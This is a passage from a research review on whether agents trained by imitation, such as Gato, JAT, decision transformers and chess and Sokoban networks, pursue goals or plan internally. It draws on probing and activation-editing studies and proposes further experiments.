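These experiments are the clearest evidence that a student can reproduce an expert's actions without pursuing its goal. They don't show that all students do this, because the networks were small, each learned a single task, and the students without the misleading cue approached expert scores as their data grew. A large, varied set of recordings may also remove some of the false associations, since a cue that predicts the expert's action in one game may be useless in another.

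### Are requested returns, prompts and improvement in context goals?

Some students receive an input that looks like a goal. A return-conditioned transformer receives a target score, and Gato can receive frames from the end of a successful episode. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a test fully captures the goal-directedness of such agents only if the goal it measures includes the instruction. For a return-conditioned agent, that goal would be "get the requested score", and an agent pursuing it should play badly when asked for a low score.

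Return conditioning passes part of this test, since requests do change how the agent plays. However, the network learns which actions tend to go with a return in the recordings, and this mixes what works with what the recorded players liked to do:

P(action | return) ∝ P(action) · P(return | action).

Suppose a game offers two gambles for 10 points. Gamble A succeeds 10% of the time and gamble B 50%, but the recorded players chose A nine times out of ten. Successful A gambles therefore make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of all recorded episodes, and successful B gambles make up 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. When asked for 10 points, a model that has learned the recordings perfectly picks A 64% of the time (9/14) and succeeds in only 24% of its attempts. An agent pursuing the 10 points would always pick B and succeed in half of them. The model does better than the recorded players, who succeeded 14% of the time, but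 it still picks A more often than B because they did.

In the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, the preference for high scores comes from a separate formula that raises the requested returns, not from the network.

Sourbut describes Gato's end-of-episode prompts as a form of goal-conditioning that needs a goal state very similar to those in training. The prompts could work this way, but Gato may use them only to recognise the task. To test this, researchers could show Gato the end of an episode that no expert produced, such as a familiar set of blocks in a new arrangement, without showing the movements that led to it. Gato would be using the picture as a goal if it built the new arrangement, but only to recognise the task if it built the nearest familiar one.

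RoboCat's goal images are a better candidate, because different images can lead to different actions from the same starting position. This pushes the network to connect its actions to the pictured outcome. It can still do so by recognising kinds of picture, so the new-arrangement test would be just as useful for RoboCat.

Improvement in context comes closer to goal pursuit. In the Dark Room tests of Algorithm Distillation, the student's route in a new room depended on where it had found the hidden goal, so fixed habits can't explain it. This fits the definition of pursuing a goal within this narrow family of rooms. Vintix's improvement is weaker evidence because the model trained on recordings with steadily falling noise and may partly be continuing that pattern.

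Moving the goal after the student has found it would make the Dark Room test harder. A student that pursues reward should notice that the old square no longer gives reward and start searching again, whereas one that only continues a typical learning curve, in which behaviour becomes steadily less exploratory, might keep returning to the old square.

### The closest evidence on generalist students

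No one seems to have directly tested whether Gato or JAT pursues goals. Neither Reed and colleagues nor Gallouédec and colleagues compared how the student and the expert respond when a goal is moved in an otherwise unchanged, familiar task.

The work of Schubert and colleagues comes closest to such a test. Their network could move new simulated bodies forward when a planner used its predictions, but not when it acted as a cloned policy. The same weights therefore held knowledge that a planner could use to move the bodies, but the cloned policy did not use it. This counts against the idea that copying skilled behaviour automatically produces a planner. It is less informative about the policy's goal, because a body that barely moves has failed for lack of skill, like the stuck path in the maze. The experts may not have planned either, and each was trained for its own body.

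In Xu and colleagues' robot tests with a new object and table surface, the OpenVLA student still put the object in the bowl in half of its attempts, while its expert almost always failed. This seems to suggest that the student pursues goals, but the change was largely one of appearance. Because of its earlier training on other robot recordings, OpenVLA may have recognised the new scene as similar to the old one and made much the same movements. Gato's success with unfamiliar block shapes could have a similar explanation, although new shapes do require somewhat different grips.

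JAT would be a good subject for a more direct test, because its weights are public and it copies BabyAI's bot almost perfectly on many levels. Researchers could let JAT set off towards a named object, move the object to another visible square, and restart the bot from the same position to see what the expert would do. If JAT turned towards the new square, they could repeat the test with changes less and less like the recordings, such as a newly blocked route that forces a detour. A student with a fixed set of habits should eventually fail where the bot still reaches the object. How unfamiliar the changes were by then would indicate how far the student's pursuit of the object extends.

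## What has been found inside the networks

Researchers can also look for goals and plans in a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute to produce an action. If a student plans, some of those numbers should represent future moves or outcomes, and changing them should change its actions.

### Gato's attention and embeddings

Reed and colleagues visualized where Gato's attention heads, the separate attention operations within a layer, draw their information from. In Breakout and block stacking, selected heads in the first of Gato's 24 layers followed the objects and regions that matter for the task.

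An attention map shows which parts of the screen the network attends to, but not what it computes from them. Attention to the ball therefore doesn't show planning, because a player that only reacts also has to look at the ball.

The second kind of picture shows how Gato represents different tasks. For each of 11 tasks, Reed and colleagues took 128 tokens from each of 100 episodes and averaged each episode's token vectors at layer 12, halfway through the network. They plotted the averages in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tends to keep similar points close together. Episodes of the same task formed clusters, and related tasks lay near each other. The cart and pole task, which was held out of training, also formed its own cluster, next to another Control Suite task.

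Averaging over 128 tokens blurs anything that changes from moment to moment, including any plan. The clusters may also largely reflect the inputs, since an Atari screen and a list of joint readings differ before the network processes them. The held-out task supports this reading, because Gato had learned no policy for it that could have produced the cluster. The clusters fit Sourbut's guess that Gato identifies the task and then runs a memorised behaviour, but they would look much the same if Gato identified the task and then planned.

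### Must a capable agent contain a model of the world?

A mathematical result suggests that some agents must have learned how their environment works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as an estimate of P(s′|s,a), the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. The proof assumes an environment with fixed rules and finitely many situations, each reachable from every other. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole situation, receives a goal and acts deterministically.

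A goal of depth n is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Anyone who can query the agent's policy can then work out an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 for goals of depth 51 and 0.0105 for goals of depth 5,001.

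In the proof, an observer gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways and watches which one it pursues. Suppose a button opens a door with an unknown probability. The agent can aim for the door to open at most 30 times in 100 presses, or more than 30 times, and its first action commits it to one of these. A competent agent will pick the more likely option, so the observer can raise or lower the threshold until the agent's choice changes, and infer the probability from that threshold.

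The theorem gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for immediate outcomes even if its policy contains no information about the size of these probabilities. In a small experiment with 20 situations and 5 actions, they recovered a fairly accurate model from an agent that failed completely at some goals, as long as it did well on average.

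None of the students described so far clearly meets the theorem's conditions. Gato and JAT mostly face one fixed aim per environment, such as a high score in Pong, and a policy for one aim need not reveal much about how the environment works. RoboCat's goal images each show a single final state, which is a goal of depth 1. The written instructions JAT receives in BabyAI are closer to the theorem's goals, but JAT can't see the whole grid, and it failed almost completely on a level with two objects to move.

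*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to agents that see only part of their environment. This removes some of the obstacles, but the method still infers the model from how an agent pursues different goals.

The theorem depends only on the policy, so if an expert met its conditions, a student that matched the expert's choices for all those goals would contain the same information about the world. Richens and colleagues stress that an agent need not use this information for planning. Schubert and colleagues' dynamics model, for example, could predict the movements of bodies that its cloned policy failed to control.

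### Reading a network and changing it

Probing is the simplest way to look for information in a network. Researchers record the activations in many situations and train a small model, the probe, to predict something from them, such as the player's move after next. Most probes are linear, meaning they only take a weighted sum of the activations, so they can't do much computation of their own. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

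The difference matters in a study of robot policies trained by imitation. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of future success in OpenVLA, Pi0.5 and other vision-language-action models, using 1,400 successful and failed episodes on simulated tasks. They gave every moment of a failed episode a value of 0. They gave each moment of a successful episode a value of 0.99 to the power of the number of steps remaining, so a moment 50 steps before success got 0.61. The table gives R², the share of the variation in these values that the best linear probe explained in new episodes of familiar tasks.

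| What the probe reads | R² |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.76 |
| Pi0.5 | 0.74 |
| DINOv2, an image network | 0.69 |
| CLIP, an image-and-text network | 0.67 |
| Random projection | 0.56 |
| Robot's joint and position readings | 0.20 |
| Time elapsed as a share of the episode | 0.03 |

When Zhang, Nie and colleagues compared two moments from the same task and timestep, a Pi0.5 probe ranked the more promising one higher about 92% of the time, so the probes were not just recognising easy tasks or late moments. But DINOv2 and CLIP, which never learned to control a robot, score nearly as high as the policies. Much of the information is therefore probably visible in the image. A plate that has slid off course looks different from one that is nearly in place, and a network can represent that difference without aiming for success.

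Zhang, Nie and colleagues also used the probe to choose actions. Pi0.5 proposed 16 action sequences, a simulator tried the first five actions of each, and a program picked one sequence. On a plate-pushing task, success rose from 26.7% to 44.3%. However, the program first looked for sequences that had succeeded in the simulator, and if it found none, it added the simulator's reward to the probe's score. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from the probe. The result also doesn't show that Pi0.5 itself uses the information, because the program made the choice outside the network.

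### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The clearest evidence of planning comes from an agent trained by reinforcement learning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 by 8 grid. Pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The network has a memory and runs three rounds of computation before each move. It learned from 250 million steps of play, without an expert to copy or a built-in model of the game.

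Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, with "never" as the value if the event won't happen. They trained linear probes to predict these facts from each layer's 32 activations at that square's position. These probes did far better than similar ones trained directly on the board, so the network had computed much of this information itself.

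The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps before its first move, the decoded plans predicted its later actions more accurately.

Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. A probe has a vector w_k for each answer k, such as "left" or "never", and adding it to the activations g at a square,

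g′ = g + w_k,

pushes the network towards representing that answer there. They built 200 levels in which the player could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. It normally took the short one. They wrote "never" on squares along the short route and added an arrow pointing into the long one. An edit counted as successful if the player solved the level by the long route.

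| Layer edited | Walking route | Walking route, random vectors | Box route | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of similar size worked much less often, so disturbing the network isn't enough to explain the detours. The player also had to finish the puzzle, which a badly damaged network would struggle to do.

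Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network also trained by reinforcement learning. Some groups of activations store future moves. The weights connecting them encode how each move changes a position, which amounts to part of a learned world model. These weights extend a route square by square from the boxes and the goals. An obstacle produces negative values that spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it.

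These studies show that an agent can learn to plan from reward alone. Some of the experts that generalist agents imitate therefore plausibly plan internally, including the agent from which Gato learned Sokoban. But neither study examined Gato or its expert, and Gato could have reached its Sokoban score whether or not it learned any planning method its expert used.

### Look-ahead in a network trained to match search

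Chess provides the best evidence about imitators. Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters that reads the board and outputs a probability for each legal move. The version studied was trained by supervised learning on the output of searches run with an earlier network, so it imitates a planner.

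Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not, because a network can solve easier positions by recognising patterns. In a typical puzzle, White gives up a knight, Black captures it, and White's rook delivers checkmate. They tested whether Leela's network represents the rook's move when it chooses the knight's.

They tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered the best move, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run. In layer 10, doing this for the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the squares with no obvious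 role in the solution lowered them by only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting that single connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a larger effect than removing all 4,095 of the head's other connections. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, Jenner and colleagues blocked these heads from passing on what the moved piece could do from its new square, and the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases.

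A probe also predicted with 92% accuracy where the third move would land, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The interventions show that Leela uses this information, which the probe result alone could not establish.

This supports Krueger's argument that copying a planner can produce something like planning, though in a limited form. Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether Leela compares several, as a search does. They also chose positions where look-ahead was especially likely. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats their analyses on puzzles that Leela gets wrong and concludes that learned habits can override its look-ahead, so a network may compute a good continuation and still play something else. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) examines the same version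 of Leela, so all this evidence comes from one family of networks.

Leela also had a better teacher than most generalist agents. It was trained to match the output of a search that considers many continuations, which rewarded the network for anticipating them. Most of Gato's experts chose their actions without an explicit search.

### Strong chess without a search program

A network's strength at a planning game doesn't show how it chooses its moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the evaluations of Stockfish, a leading chess program that searches ahead. They had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games, which gave 15.3 billion estimates. Their player uses the transformer to rate each legal move and picks the highest-rated one.

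The largest transformer, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online chess games against people. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish, which supplied the training data. Only 1.3% of the puzzles started from positions in the training data, so the transformer can't have memorised the answers and must have learned something general about how to evaluate a position.

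Ruoss and colleagues also compared training targets, using a 9-million-parameter transformer. One version learned to copy Stockfish's best move, as Gato copies its experts' actions, and solved 65.7% of the puzzles. Another learned to predict the value of every move and solved 83.3%. Most of this difference seems to come from the amount of data, because each position provides one best move but about 30 move values. The gap largely closed when the researchers trained all the versions on the same number of examples.

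These results show that supervised training can compress much of what a search program finds into a network that runs without one. Ruoss and colleagues didn't probe the network for future moves, so it may have learned to look ahead, to judge very well which positions are promising, or both. Jenner and colleagues note that the network resembles Leela in design and strength and may have learned similar look-ahead.

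The transformer's behaviour in winning positions suggests that it doesn't keep a plan from one move to the next. When several moves all seemed certain to win, it sometimes switched between different ways of winning and could end up drawing. It has no memory of its earlier moves, and its training data gave a checkmate in three and a checkmate in five the same value. For online games, Ruoss and colleagues added a rule that let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions, so those games involved some search.

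### Inside decision transformers

The study closest to Gato's training method examines MemoryDT, a small decision transformer with three layers. Joseph Bloom trained it to copy an agent that had learned a grid-world task through PPO. The agent starts next to a ball or a key, walks down a corridor, and must turn left or right towards the matching object. It normally sees the first object only at the start, so it has to remember which one it was. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* reports that the training data consisted of 24,000 episodes. In two thirds of them, the expert acted much more randomly than usual, so it strayed from its normal path and the data included some examples of it recovering.

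In *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, Bloom and Bailey (2023) found a direction in the network's vectors for keys and balls that separates the two wherever the first object might appear. To test whether the network uses this direction, they added two false objects to the first frame, such as two balls when the real object was a key. In most cases, this shifted the preference for left or right 80% to 90% as far as swapping the real object did. Changing the activations directly along the same direction had a similar effect. In one arrangement, though, reversing this signal didn't reverse the choice when the user had requested a high return.

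MemoryDT therefore has an internal signal for which object to match, and this signal affects its actions. The signal might work as a goal, or as a switch between two memorised turns. The task has only one real decision, so it can't show which. In one of the four arrangements, MemoryDT also turns round to look at the first object again. This resembles deliberate information-gathering, but MemoryDT may be copying a detour in the expert's recordings.

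Research on larger decision transformers has made less progress. *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* (2024) notes that researchers have fewer tools for studying these networks than for studying language models. Its analysis relies on attention maps, which have the same weakness as Gato's.

*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) finds that language models trained on written plans partly learn the rules of the planning problems. Their internal representations are robust to small changes, but their plans get worse on unfamiliar problems. Adding more exploratory random walks to the training data improved plans on these problems.

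### The comparison still to be made

Nobody seems to have published a study comparing the internals of a reinforcement-learned expert with those of its clone. Bloom planned to compare MemoryDT's action preferences with its expert's, and a return-conditioned student with a behaviour-cloned one, but listed both as future work.

Sokoban would be a good place to start, because Bush and colleagues have shown how to find and edit an expert's plans. Researchers could record that expert's play and train three students on it by behaviour cloning: a network of the same design, a transformer like Gato, and a transformer that learns Sokoban along with many other tasks. Before looking for plans in the students, researchers would check that they solve about as many ordinary levels as the expert, since a plan might be missing only because of poor training.

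Each student would need its own probes, trained to predict its own future moves, since it might store a plan differently from the expert. The researchers would then write "never" along the short route and see whether the student takes the long one. If the edit worked in the clone with the expert's design but not in the transformers, the network's design would matter more than imitation. If it worked in the single-task transformer but not in the generalist, the likely reason would be that the generalist shares one network among many tasks. If it worked in none of them, the students might still plan in a way that linear probes miss, so the researchers would also have to test them on levels where a new wall blocks the usual route.

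Editing a route tests whether the network has a plan, but not whether that plan serves a goal. To test for a goal, the researchers could change the network's representation of a target's position while leaving the board as it is. If the network then planned routes to the false target and pushed a box there, its representation of the outcome would be guiding its moves. Making the same edit in the expert would show whether the student had learned this from the recordings or whether the expert worked differently.

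Researchers could also vary the number of levels in the recordings. If planning is easier to learn than a long list of memorised moves, as Krueger's argument suggests, editable plans should start to appear only in students trained on many levels.
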